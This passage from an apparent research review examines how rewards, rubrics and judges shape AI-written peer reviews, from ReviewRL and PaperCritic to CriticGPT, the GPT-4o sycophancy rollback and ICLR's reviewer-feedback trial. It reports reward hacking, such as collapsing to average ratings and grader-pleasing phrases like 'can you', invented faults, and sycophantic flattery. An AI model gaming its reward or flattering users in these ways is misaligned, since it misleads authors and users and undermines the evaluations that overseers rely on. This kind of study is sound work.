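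A comparison of human and GPT-4 comments on 20 papers suggests another reason to keep criteria separate. A small model trained on RevUtil scored the human comments significantly higher on actionability, grounding and verifiability, but scored the GPT-4 comments slightly higher on helpfulness, which is supposed to combine the other three. The helpfulness difference wasn't significant and may be noise, but it could also reflect something the other criteria don't measure. When one of the researchers scored the comments by hand, the human comments scored higher, but none of the differences was significant.

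Other researchers now use RevUtil's criteria or its scoring model, so the same limits apply to their results. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) used the model to compare reviews across conferences and years, and reports that its agreement with people was 0.51 for actionability and 0.53 for grounding. *ProReviewer* (2026) uses the model as one of three judges of AI-written reviews, and *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) defines actionability and grounding in similar ways.

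### Grounding without substance

Models can write reviews that seem grounded but contain nothing useful. Duan and Li created many such reviews to test their defect detector, TADDLE. They had four language models review 50 ICLR papers in the role of nine kinds of reviewer, three competent and six that each had a particular fault. Eighteen experts then judged the 1,800 reviews.

One fault, lack of constructiveness, is criticism that sounds specific but gives the authors no direction for revision. The instructions for this role suggest borrowing the paper's technical terms for complaints such as "the model's relaxation is too loose". Another fault, unsubstantiated claims, is criticism that cites a formula, figure or section without explaining how it supports the point. Under the general instructions, even the faulty reviewers had to tie their criticisms to specific parts of the paper.

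On the bird paper, such a comment might read: "The treatment of forest recordings in Section 3 limits the strength of the results in Table 2." It mentions the paper's subject, a section and a table, but the authors couldn't tell from it what to change. A judge that only looked for references to the paper's contents would rate it as highly as the valid criticism about tuning.

The experts found unsubstantiated claims in 28% and a lack of constructiveness in 8% of the 1,170 reviews for which Duan and Li report figures. These rates don't measure how often models make such comments naturally, because the researchers had asked the models for these faults. However, they show that references are a weak sign of quality, since models can supply them on request.

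ReviewGrounder produced a milder example without any instruction to be unhelpful. Its sample review of a paper on faster language models included a criticism that the experiments covered only a few models, with a request for tests on larger models or vision models and "(Section 4)" at the end. The request may be reasonable, but it is close to the standard call for more datasets, with the names of the tested models and a section number added. Another comment identified specific settings missing from Section 3.1 that readers would need to reproduce one component. Both comments are grounded, but the one about missing settings is much more informative for the authors.

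Simple measurements of the text, such as length and the number of citations, don't solve this problem because they reveal little when every review looks polished. Duan and Li retrained several versions of an existing detector that relies on such measurements. One version flagged almost every review as defective, and another flagged none.

Agreement among the experts also varied by fault. When two experts separately labelled 90 of the reviews, their unweighted kappa was 0.94 for hostility, 0.70 for unsubstantiated claims and only 0.38 for misreadings of the paper. It was −0.03 for lack of constructiveness, but that fault was so rare that the figure means little. Experts can apparently recognise a hostile review much more reliably than one that misreads the paper. This may be partly why rubrics so often include tone, even when it doesn't distinguish the systems under test.

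### Checking criticisms against the paper

ReviewBench checks for false claims but gives them little weight. Li and colleagues tested this by inserting invented claims, such as fake record-breaking results, into 100 papers. ReviewGrounder's penalty for false claims rose from 0.17 to 0.41, but its total score fell only from 11.00 to 10.43, and its tone score stayed at 2.00.

*Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) describes a more direct test of validity. A language model receives a criticism and the full paper, and looks for whatever the reviewer said was missing. It can reject the criticism only by quoting at least eight consecutive words from the paper, and a program checks that the quotation appears there. To accept the criticism, the model must list at least three terms it searched for.

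This truth check could catch the false comment about forests, because Section 3 states where the test recordings came from. But it doesn't measure whether a criticism is important or fair. The complaint that the bird paper lacks additional datasets would pass because it is true. A useful comment should also pass the grounding check, which would reject generic comments like this one but, used alone, would accept specific falsehoods. Somebody still has to judge whether a comment that passes both checks matters.

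The test can confirm that something is missing from a paper, but not that something in it is wrong, such as an incorrect table entry or a faulty proof step. It also uses the final version of each paper, so it may reject a criticism that was correct when the reviewer made it but that the authors have since addressed.

Loc and colleagues check validity before counting the flaws a reviewer found. Their judge reads the paper, discards false or invented criticisms, and combines the rest from human and AI reviews into a list of known flaws. A separate score measures how well each review supports its points with references to the paper or other research.

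| Reviewer | Support for its points (0 to 1) | Share of critical flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.49 | 31% |
| CycleReviewer | 0.48 | 22% |
| DeepReview | 0.48 | 35% |

The three support scores are almost identical, but the reviewers differed considerably in how many critical flaws they found. How well reviewers support their points is apparently a poor guide to whether they find the most important problems. The list of flaws is incomplete, however, because it can't include any that every reviewer missed.

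*PRISM*'s constructiveness score rates comments on whether they are actionable, specific, justified and professional, and whether they include a solution, but not on whether they are true.

TADDLE uses separate steps to compare a review's factual claims with the paper, classify errors, look for useful suggestions, and identify bias or hostility. On 90 test reviews, it agreed with experts 90% of the time on whether a review was defective, compared with 69% if every review had been labeled sound. TADDLE found 75% of the defective reviews.

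Duan and Li then removed one step at a time. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of defective reviews that the system finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.74 without the fact-checking step, and to 0.68 without the step for bias and hostility. Tone was therefore more informative here than in ReviewBench, probably because the researchers had deliberately included hostile and biased reviewers. Whether a tone criterion is useful depends on which faults the reviews have.

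Careful checking is also slow. TADDLE took about 11 minutes and processed 160,000 tokens for each ICLR review. Checking only for politeness and section numbers would take much less time and computation, so those criteria are tempting for anyone who has to score thousands of reviews or use the scores as a training reward.

### Kind wording and measures of sycophancy

A kind tone earns a higher score under peer-review rubrics but counts as a possible sign of sycophancy in some tests. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* examines this conflict using posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Three of its four automated indicators of social sycophancy come from *ELEPHANT* and cover emotional validation, indirect language and acceptance of the user's framing. The fourth is the positivity measure from Sharma and colleagues' feedback test.

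The researchers also scored each reply for receptiveness, a way of speaking that shows willingness to engage with another person's view, even while disagreeing. Receptive people acknowledge that person's perspective, point out areas of agreement and hedge their own claims. Among replies that told the user they were in the wrong, receptiveness correlated at 0.64 with the number of sycophancy indicators.

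A correlation can't show that the wording caused the higher sycophancy scores. GPT-5.6 Terra's rewrites of human replies are better evidence, because they triggered more of the indicators while keeping the original verdict in 97.9% of cases.

In an experiment, 200 people compared original replies with receptive versions that reached the same verdict. They rated the receptive versions of human replies 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale, but those of model replies only 0.13 points higher, probably because the original model replies were already much more receptive. Similarly, most models in ReviewBench had almost no room left to improve their tone.

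People who agreed that the user was in the wrong also preferred the receptive versions, so sympathy with the user doesn't explain the preference. Neither does the verdict, which was the same in both versions. Naveed and Fain couldn't settle whether people had disliked their objective model's manner or its disagreement. This result helps with that question by showing that manner can matter a great deal when the original is blunt, as many of the Reddit replies were. But the rewrites may also have been more fluent, which could account for some of the gain.

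These results suggest that a tone score can't show whether feedback is sycophantic, because ReviewBench would reward much of the considerate wording that the sycophancy indicators penalize. A better test would measure whether the criticism and verdict change when the user's identity or opinion changes, and would score tone separately.

The researchers used a test of this kind for moral advice. They gave a model the same dispute twice, once from the user's perspective and once in the third person, and compared how much blame it assigned:

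deference = share of cases with less blame in the user's version + half of the ties

A score of 0.5 means that the model doesn't favour the user. The researchers then tried two ways of making replies more receptive. They either asked for a receptive reply from the start or had the model reach a judgment first and then reword its reply without changing that judgment.

| Deference to the user | Original replies | Receptive from the start | Judgment first, then rewording |
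|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Asking for a receptive reply moved both models' judgments towards the user. Having the models judge first almost entirely avoided this and still made their replies much more receptive. Adding "be constructive" to a reviewing prompt might therefore change the verdict as well as the wording. Developers could reduce this risk by having the model decide on its criticisms before it works on their tone.

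Nobody has shown that this works for reviews of papers. The study covered only moral advice, where the researchers could compare a single judgment about blame. A review contains many separate criticisms, and a reworded version could drop the one about unequal tuning and still recommend rejection. A test for reviews would have to check that the reworded version kept every criticism.

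## Training experiments: what happens when the reward changes

The agreement penalty and the contrastive examples for reward models both aim to remove a known bias from a reward. Several research groups have instead trained models specifically to review papers, and each group rewarded something different. They all used small open models with four to eight billion parameters, so their results give some idea of how much the choice of reward matters, although their data and tests also differed.

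The simplest method is imitation, which *OpenReviewer* (Idahl and Ahmadi, 2025) used. *ReviewRL* (Zeng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) rewarded ratings close to those of human reviewers and reviews that an LLM judge preferred. *REM-CTX* (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2026) rewarded the model for each kind of content it included, and *ProReviewer* rewarded technical depth and grounding. Two other projects come closer to rewarding validity. *ActReview* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) drew on authors' replies to their reviewers, and *PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) rewarded criticisms that were true and important and covered the reviewed paper's known flaws.

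| System | What training rewards | How a model could gain without finding a true flaw | Did the researchers test for this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenReviewer, by Idahl and Ahmadi | No reward; the model imitates 79,000 expert reviews | Copy reviewers' usual complaints and typical ratings | No |
| ReviewRL, by Zeng and colleagues | Ratings near the human average; winning a comparison with a reference review | Guess a typical rating and look more thorough than the reference | Partly: an LLM judge scored factual accuracy |
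| REM-CTX, by Taechoyotin and Acuna | Nine aspect scores, including praise; agreement with notes on figures and novelty | Praise, summarise and repeat the notes | No, but they reported that criticism declined |
| *ProReviewer* | Required parts, technical depth, grounding, ratings near the human average | Write detailed, well-cited criticism that is wrong | Yes: planted errors and a human audit |
| ActReview, by Ma and colleagues | Meeting a rubric written for each case | Produce a plausible complaint of whatever type the prompt names | Yes: expert checks, and prompts naming weaknesses the paper lacks |
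| PaperCritic, by Ryu and colleagues | The share of comments that are sound and substantive, and the share of known flaws covered | Phrase doubts so that a checker can't fault them | Partly: a second LLM grader and a very small expert comparison |

### Imitating experts and matching their ratings

Idahl and Ahmadi collected 141,000 reviews of ICLR and NeurIPS papers and cut them to about 79,000, mainly by dropping those whose writers weren't confident. They trained a Llama model to reproduce these reviews and tested it on 400 later papers. The resulting model, OpenReviewer, gave an average rating of 5.4 out of 10, the same as the human reviewers. The original Llama model averaged 8.1, GPT-4o 7.7 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 7.6. Training the model to imitate human reviews therefore removed the leniency from its average rating without any reward.

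It's easy to get the average right without judging papers well. The human ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2 points. If they followed a bell curve, a reviewer that gave every paper 5.4 would miss the human rating by about 0.96 points on average, the same as OpenReviewer's average error. OpenReviewer's ratings did vary, though, with a standard deviation of 1.1. Random ratings with that much variation would have missed by about 1.3 points, so OpenReviewer can probably tell better papers from worse ones to some extent. But Żurawicki and colleagues found that its ratings hardly agreed with each other when the prompt's wording changed.

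Idahl and Ahmadi assessed the review text by asking GPT-4o which of two reviews was closer to the human ones. GPT-4o chose OpenReviewer's review in 60–76% of comparisons, depending on the rival. Idahl and Ahmadi acknowledge that similarity to human reviews may not equal quality. A model can resemble human reviewers by asking for more datasets as often as they do.

ReviewRL also starts with imitation and then adds reinforcement learning. Half of its reward depends mainly on the rating:

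rating reward = exp(−(s − ŝ)² / 2σ²)

Here s is the average human rating, ŝ is the model's rating, and σ controls how quickly the reward falls as the two move apart. The other half is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the model's review to a reference review, and 0 if it doesn't.

If σ is 1, a rating of 6 earns 0.88 on a paper that people rated 5.5, but only 0.01 on a paper they rated 3. A large share of the training papers had ratings between 5 and 6, so answering 6 every time would earn a good reward. When Zeng and colleagues skipped the imitation stage, the model did roughly that. In response, they trained on fewer papers with middling ratings and more with very high or very low ones. This helped only partly by itself, but combined with imitation it produced ratings across the full range.

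Training with the rating reward made the model's ratings agree more with people's. On 472 test papers spread evenly across the rating scale, the rank correlation between the two rose from 0.34 after imitation training to 0.63 after reinforcement learning.

When Zeng and colleagues rewarded a model only for its ratings, it became better at predicting a verdict but not at explaining it. They found its written reviews overly generic. An LLM judge gave these reviews 3.96 out of 5 for analytical depth, compared with 3.99 before reinforcement learning and 4.18 with the full reward.

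With the full reward, the judge's score for the correctness of claims rose from 4.18 to 4.52. But all seven of the judge's scores rose together, much as the ratings of padded reviews did at NeurIPS, so they may mostly reflect one general impression. No experts checked the claims. Reinforcement learning lasted only 15 steps, which may be too few for a model to learn to exploit its judge.

### A reward that includes praise

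In REM-CTX, eight scores estimate how fully a review covers criticism, praise, examples, importance, methods, presentation, results and suggestions. A ninth measures how much the review's wording overlaps with the paper's. Taechoyotin and Acuna added the nine scores with equal weight. None depends on whether a criticism is true, and a review can score well on most of them by summarising the paper in a friendly way.

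Two other rewards encourage the model to use notes that other language models prepared about the paper's figures and novelty. Each reward is the fraction of the review's sentences on that topic that agree with the notes. A review with a single sentence on novelty that repeats the notes therefore earns the full point, while a review with three sentences on novelty, one of which disagrees with the notes, earns only two thirds. This resembles sycophancy, except that the model is rewarded for agreeing with the notes rather than with the user.

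During training, criticism was the only aspect whose score fell, and it was negatively correlated with most other aspects, including praise, importance and the discussion of results. Taechoyotin and Acuna note this trade-off and suggest that future rewards should group related aspects.

The result is suggestive, but it doesn't show that rewarding praise caused the decline. The researchers didn't train a version without the praise score, so other aspects may have crowded out criticism instead. They also standardised each curve, so the curves show the direction of the change but not its size.

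The finished REM-CTX system had a higher total score than any of the six systems it was compared with. Systems built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored relatively high on criticism and suggestions but relatively low on praise, so REM-CTX's lead depends partly on counting praise as part of quality.

### Depth, grounding and planted errors

ProReviewer reads a paper section by section and keeps a log of claims to verify, open questions and findings. Every strength or weakness in its final review must cite entries in the log. ReviewGrounder has to cite the paper for each major criticism, but ProReviewer's log also records how the model reached its conclusion.

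During training, the model loses reward for invalid actions, such as finishing before it has read all the main sections. It gains reward for including a summary, a rating, at least one weakness and at least one strength, even if the paper has no strength worth mentioning. GPT-OSS-120B scores technical depth and grounding. The last component compares the rating with the human average:

rating reward = 1 − |ŝ − s| / 9

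The rating reward is very lenient, since missing by two points lowers it by only 0.22. ProReviewer scored 0.88 on this measure in testing, which corresponds to an average miss of about 1.1 points. The reward therefore does little to train the model to distinguish between papers.

A false criticism could score highly under these rewards if it was confident and detailed, so the researchers tested ProReviewer on 115 papers that each contained one planted error in a finding, result or conclusion. Its reviews mentioned 27% of the errors. The researchers' reconstruction of ReviewRL mentioned 17%, and two models trained only by imitation, DeepReview and CycleReviewer, mentioned 5% and 2%. All four started from the same base model and used the same training papers.

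The reconstructed ReviewRL had the same reward functions as ProReviewer, so the ten-point gap between them probably comes from how ProReviewer reads papers and keeps notes. The gap between ReviewRL and the imitation models suggests that reward training helps too, although none of the rewards were specifically for finding planted errors. AI-Scientist-v2, a prompting method applied to a model about fifty times larger, found 21% of the planted errors.

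ProReviewer still missed nearly three quarters of the errors. The model had recorded some of these in its log but left them out of the review. A reward for finding errors wouldn't necessarily fix this unless it also covered reporting them.

The main result counts the errors found but not the false criticisms made. A separate audit partly fills this gap. Two people checked 120 points from 30 reviews and found that the model's log supported 98% of them, but only 87% of the cited log entries were faithful to the paper. The main faults were misread tables and explanations that weren't in the paper. The citation rule evidently keeps the review consistent with the log, but it can't correct mistakes in the log.

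Reinforcement learning also raised the share of reviews that followed the required format, from 29% after imitation training to 99%. This accounts for much of the improvement in *ProReviewer*'s average scores.

### Learning from authors' rebuttals

When authors reply to a review, they often say what they will do about each complaint. Ma and colleagues used these replies to teach a model to suggest useful revisions. They split reviews of 15,819 papers into individual weaknesses, matched each one with the authors' reply, and had GPT-5.4 rewrite the pair as a criticism with a suggested fix. The rewritten comment had to read like part of the original review, so it couldn't mention the reply. Human auditors checked 500 of these comments and judged 85% acceptable.

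Their model, ActReview, first learned to imitate these comments. For reinforcement learning, GPT-5.4 wrote a separate rubric for each case after seeing the reviewer's complaint, relevant passages of the paper, two good example responses and several attempts by the model. Each rubric has hard constraints, such as not inventing content, and weighted requirements that GPT-5.4 scores from 1 to 5:

reward = 0 if the response breaks a hard constraint; otherwise the sum of weight × (score − 1) / 4

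One rubric was for a paper on point clouds, which are sets of points that describe three-dimensional shapes. It rewarded the model for pointing out that the paper's toy experiment had no numerical results, or that nobody had tested the method on noisy or incomplete shapes. It penalised stock complaints about missing baselines, whereas a generic rubric would reward almost any request for more experiments.

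A rubric can be this specific only if its writer already knows about the flaw, and here a human reviewer has found it.

Ma and colleagues compared this reward with two simpler ones. In one, an LLM judge scored each response without a rubric, and the other used the same rubric for every case.

| Training | Accuracy of criticisms | Overall quality of criticisms | Usefulness of suggestions for revision | Overall quality of suggestions |
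|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 62.1 | 59.4 | 65.2 | 62.8 |
| Fixed rubric | 60.0 | 60.7 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| Judge without a rubric | 65.8 | 65.1 | 72.4 | 68.7 |
| Rubric for each case | 68.5 | 69.3 | 77.6 | 73.4 |

The fixed rubric was no better than imitation alone and slightly lowered three of the four scores. Explicit criteria therefore don't automatically improve on a judge's overall opinion. They seem to help when they describe what matters in the specific paper being reviewed.

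GPT-5.4 wrote the rubrics, supplied much of the reward and gave the scores in this comparison, so the model may have learned to suit GPT-5.4's preferences. Ma and colleagues partly addressed this by having people and Claude compare ActReview with other systems. Their preferences were similar to GPT-5.4's, but Ma and colleagues didn't have them repeat the comparison of rewards.

Relying on rebuttals also favours criticism that is easy to address. The benchmark keeps only complaints that authors answered with a concrete revision, and the researchers acknowledge that this leaves out irreparable flaws and deep disagreements. A request for one more dataset is usually easier to satisfy in a rebuttal than a fatal objection. The benchmark could also keep a false complaint, because authors may offer to clarify a passage that the reviewer misread.

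To check validity directly, Ma and colleagues had experts find 175 weaknesses in 50 recent papers without looking at the papers' reviews. They then told each system which type of weakness to discuss, and two other people graded its comments from 0 to 2. ActReview and GPT-5.1 scored almost the same for whether the weaknesses they described were valid (1.68 and 1.67), but ActReview scored higher for whether its suggested revisions would solve the problem (1.70 compared with 1.23).

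Technical errors appeared in 28% of ActReview's comments and 29% of GPT-5.1's. ActReview more often presented one possible revision as strictly necessary (17% compared with 6%). ActReview's training seems to have made its advice more useful without making its criticism more accurate.

This test made it easier to find a true flaw, because an expert had already established that the paper had a weakness of the named type. In normal use, nobody knows this in advance. Because every training case involved a real complaint, a model could learn that there is always something to criticise.

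The researchers tested for this with 360 prompts that named a type of weakness the paper didn't appear to have, so the correct answer was "None". ActReview gave that answer 78% of the time, GPT-5.1 31% and DeepReviewer 12%. ActReview's figure was already 71% after imitation training, and reinforcement learning added the other 7 points. On the 1,000 cases with real complaints, ActReview still gave an answer other than "None" 95% of the time.

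Even ActReview's error rate matters if someone uses it to check a whole paper. If the paper has genuine weaknesses of three of the 17 types in its classification, ActReview would raise a weakness for nearly all three at these rates. But it would also invent weaknesses for about three of the other 14 types, and GPT-5.1 would invent them for nine or ten. The real proportion could differ, because the researchers favoured types unlike anything the human reviewers had raised, and these are probably easier to reject.

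### CriticGPT and the opposite danger

OpenAI had encountered the problem of invented faults two years earlier with CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes how OpenAI paid people to insert subtle bugs into the code and explain each one as if they had found it during a review. Because the inserted bugs were known, raters comparing several critiques could see whether each one had caught the bug. OpenAI trained a reward model on their ratings and used it to train CriticGPT with reinforcement learning.

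CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than people paid to review the code, but it also reported problems that didn't exist, which could mislead readers. Critiques that reported more problems generally caught more bugs but also included more false reports. The researchers could adjust this balance when generating critiques by changing how strongly they favoured ones that highlighted more passages of code. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer nonexistent problems.

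Inventing faults is the opposite of flattery, but it is also a response to reward. A critic that is rewarded for finding faults and penalized little for inventing them will invent them.

Researchers have since used planted errors to test reviewers of papers, as with ProReviewer, but none of the six paper-reviewing systems trained on them. Planting a realistic flaw in a research paper is much harder than planting a bug in a short program. ActReview measures the tendency to invent faults with prompts about absent weaknesses, and PaperCritic's reward accounts for both sides of the trade-off during training.

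### Rewarding true and important criticism

Ryu and colleagues call a comment sound if its premises are correct according to the paper or knowledge of the field. They call it substantive if it raises at least a moderate concern that one of the paper's main claims, or the central evidence for it, may not hold. In the bird paper example, the false comment about test forests isn't sound. The request for more datasets may be sound but probably isn't substantive, and the tuning criticism is both sound and substantive.

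Their reward combines two quantities:

precision = sound and substantive comments in the review / all comments in the review

recall = known flaws that the review covers / all known flaws

reward = F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the bird paper has two known flaws, including the unequal tuning, and a review contains the tuning criticism, the dataset request and the false comment about forests. Precision is 1/3 and recall is 1/2, so the reward is 0.40. Deleting the two bad comments raises it to 0.67, while deleting only the tuning criticism reduces it to zero. A comment must be at least as specific as the reference comment to count as covering a known flaw, so a vague complaint gets no credit for a flaw the reference describes precisely.

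This reward requires a list of known flaws. Ryu and colleagues split the human reviews of 989 ICLR papers into separate comments and added comments written by GPT-5.2, for a total of 23,215. GPT-5.4 scored each comment on soundness, how directly it challenged a main claim, and how seriously it undermined that claim. It classified 27% as both sound and substantive, 28% as only sound, and 45% as unsound or uncertain.

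Three doctoral students independently labelled 226 of the comments. Their labels for whether a comment was both sound and substantive had an average correlation of 0.62 with GPT-5.4's and 0.60 with one another's. GPT-5.4 was therefore about as reliable as another student, but the students agreed only moderately with one another.

Going by the published totals, GPT-5.4 labelled about 12% of the human comments sound and substantive, compared with 52% of GPT-5.2's. If those labels are right, a model that imitates human reviews mostly learns to write comments that are wrong or unimportant. But GPT-5.4 may be generous to comments from a closely related model. The agreement figures don't separate human comments from GPT-5.2's, so they don't show whether it is. Nearly three quarters of the known flaws came from GPT-5.2, so the reward partly measures how well a model reproduces GPT-5.2's criticism.

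### What each part of the reward does

The researchers trained a model with four billion parameters and then retrained it with parts of the reward missing. GPT-5.4 graded all the results on 100 test papers. The last column averages the F1 scores of individual papers, so it differs from the F1 calculated from average precision and recall.

| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | 29.6% | 11.2% |
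| Imitation of good comments | 23.0% | 25.6% | 16.6% |
| Full reward | 47.4% | 51.4% | 45.1% |
| Without the reward for covering known flaws | 65.0% | 10.3% | 13.2% |
| Without the soundness check | 13.1% | 53.0% | 17.6% |
| Without the substantiveness check | 52.8% | 35.2% | 36.1% |

When the reward covered only the quality of the comments, the model learned to be cautious. Two thirds of its comments were good, but together they covered only a tenth of the known flaws. When the reward ignored soundness, the model covered as many flaws as before, but 87% of its comments were unsound or unimportant. CriticGPT's researchers had faced the same trade-off.

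The checker also has to be reasonably good. PaperCritic's soundness checker was a small model trained to copy GPT-5.4's judgments, and its scores had a correlation of just 0.41 with GPT-5.4's. Ryu and colleagues repeated the experiment using the same small model before it had learned to copy GPT-5.4, when the correlation was near zero (−0.06). Precision was then only 20%, less than half of what the better checker achieved. This supports the theory's prediction that better checking favours true criticism, and suggests that the checking doesn't have to be perfect.

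PaperCritic outscored every larger model in the comparison, but its 5.8-point lead over the best of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had a 95% confidence interval that included zero (−0.8 to 12.6). Claude Opus 5 covered 74% of the known flaws, far more than PaperCritic, but GPT-5.4 rated only 29% of its comments as sound and substantive. An author who can quickly dismiss bad comments might reasonably prefer Opus 5.

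A different grader, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also ranked PaperCritic first. The human evidence is much more limited. Seven experts each compared one PaperCritic review with one by DeepSeek, and five preferred PaperCritic's. They chose the more useful review and the best comments but didn't check whether each comment was true, so it is still unknown whether expert grading would confirm PaperCritic's precision.

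### Transfer to code, contracts and stories

Ryu and colleagues then tested whether training on machine-learning papers helped with other kinds of work. They used 50 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, taken from Kim and colleagues' benchmark, as well as code changes, legal contracts edited to conflict with the law, and deliberately damaged stories.

| Work reviewed | Recall, untrained | Recall after imitation | Recall after reward training | Precision, untrained | Precision after reward training |
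|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 30.0% | 33.3% | 49.7% | 34.0% | 76.3% |
| Code | 8.9% | 1.0% | 17.0% | 7.7% | 8.3% |
| Contracts | 15.0% | 11.5% | 37.3% | 13.7% | 14.7% |
| Stories | 78.0% | 74.0% | 90.0% | Not measured | Not measured |

Imitation made the model worse at everything except scientific papers, perhaps because the model learned habits specific to conference reviews. Reward training more than reversed these losses, an encouraging sign that a model can learn something general about looking for flaws.

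The improvement outside science was nearly all in recall, though. For code and contracts, precision rose by one point or less, and about nine in ten of the model's comments on code still matched no problem that a human reviewer had raised. Some of these comments may have identified real problems that the reviewers missed, which the measure doesn't credit. The story test measured only whether any comment addressed the main problem, so adding false criticisms would not lower the score.

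Longer comments may also explain part of the gain. On the ICLR test papers, PaperCritic wrote about 50% more text than the untrained model in the same number of comments. The tests on other kinds of work didn't limit comment length, and a longer comment has more chances to mention a known problem.

### Safe ways to phrase a doubt

Reinforcement learning also made PaperCritic's comments more alike. The words "can you" appeared in none of its comments after imitation training and in 72% after reinforcement learning. The phrase "but it is unclear that" rose from 0.3% of comments to 42%.

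The grader was more likely to count comments with these phrases as sound, by 16 points for "can you" and 11 for "but it is unclear that". These comments also matched known flaws slightly more often. One of them asked for numerical evidence that some artificially altered images lay where the paper said they did, but didn't claim that they lay elsewhere. The grader counted it as sound, and it matched a criticism on the reference list.

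A likely explanation is that a request for evidence makes few claims that a checker could find false. Ryu and colleagues leave the cause to future work, but if this explanation is right, the model has learned a new kind of safe comment. Asking for evidence is better than asking for more datasets, because the request concerns a particular claim in the paper and must still count as substantive. It can also be the honest way to express a doubt. But the bird paper already says that its authors tuned only their own program, so a reviewer who only asked whether the comparison was fair would understate what the paper shows.

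The opposite habit also grew. Complaints about inconsistent notation rose from 0.3% of comments to 9.5%, even though they were 25 percentage points less likely to be sound than other comments. In one such complaint, the model called an equation wrong and offered a correction identical to the original.

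## Evidence from systems in use

PaperCritic and similar systems are small models that learned from a single published reward. Commercial chatbots learn from many rewards at once, and their developers seldom disclose what those rewards are. OpenAI partly described its rewards after its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, because it had to explain how an overly agreeable model had got through its tests.

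### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation, and on Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI called the withdrawn model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributed them to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it added that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

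The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

To illustrate how this could happen with invented numbers, suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If users' ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the frank answer leads by 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.06. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.08. At β = 0.1, a model that initially gave both answers equally often would flatter 35% of the time in the first case and 69% in the second. The flattering answer takes the lead once users' ratings exceed about 29% of the total. Two changes that each raised their share from 20% to 25% would therefore look harmless when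 tested separately, but would favour flattery when combined.

Before its release, the model generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts. The same was true of A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the model while OpenAI tracked their ratings, preferences and usage. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' unease because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

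The A/B tests were unlikely to reveal the problem because they partly measured what the new reward had encouraged. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, just as Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model did well when judges used its training rubric.

The case is good evidence that users can approve of a model that its developer soon considers too sycophantic to keep, but weaker evidence that their ratings caused the sycophancy. OpenAI also named changes to the model's memory of users and its use of fresher data as possible causes, and said that each change had looked beneficial by itself. It called this an early assessment and didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so no single cause is established. OpenAI published no figures for how the update affected feedback on users' work.

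### Rules for honest feedback

When the update went out, OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode* quotes an earlier version that said models should act like a "firm sounding board" instead of "a sponge that doles out praise". The rule had little effect on the release because no required test checked whether the model followed it. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presented a set of tests for how well OpenAI's models follow the whole Model Spec.

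OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 and retired much of its detailed guidance on style. The company's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says the guidance now follows five values, including honesty and transparency. The most basic is faithfulness to human intent, which means serving what people value and normally treating their instructions as the clearest sign of it. This principle should favour frank feedback, since an author who asks for a critique presumably values a better paper more than a compliment. But the model has to infer what the author wants, and it could easily misread an author who seems anxious for reassurance.

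Anthropic's constitution for Claude has a similar rule, but Gaebler and colleagues' test of Gemma showed that a model given the document may not follow the rule.

### An AI adviser for reviewers

In 2025, ICLR used a language model to criticise reviews instead of papers. Thakkar and colleagues built the system to catch vague, mistaken or unprofessional comments. Only the reviewer and the conference's organisers could see its advice, and reviewers were free to ignore it.

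The researchers randomly divided the papers into three groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were eligible for advice. This put 22,467 reviews in the feedback group and 22,364 in the control group. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system read it alongside the paper. Two copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet each drafted advice, a third merged the drafts, a fourth removed errors and trivial points, and a fifth formatted the result. Processing each review cost about 50 cents.

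Automated tests then checked the advice. It had to contain a suggestion and not only praise, address the reviewer and not the paper's authors, add to what the reviewer had already written, and follow the right format. If the advice failed, the system started again, and after a second failure it sent nothing. Of the reviews, 18,946 received advice, 2,692 didn't need any, and 829 got none because their advice failed the tests.

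The test for empty praise allowed praise that came with a suggestion. The instructions to the drafting models banned all praise, but one published example of the advice begins by calling the reviewer's question excellent.

| | Control group | Feedback group |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews revised before authors could see them | 9.4% | 26.6% |
| Average words added to a review | 7 | 21 |
| Average length of authors' rebuttals, in words | 807 | 855 |
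| Average length of reviewers' replies to rebuttals, in words | 110 | 116 |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

The 26.6% covers only reviews that received advice. Acceptance rates differed slightly between papers with at least one review in the feedback group and papers with none, but the difference was not statistically significant. Average scores didn't change significantly either.

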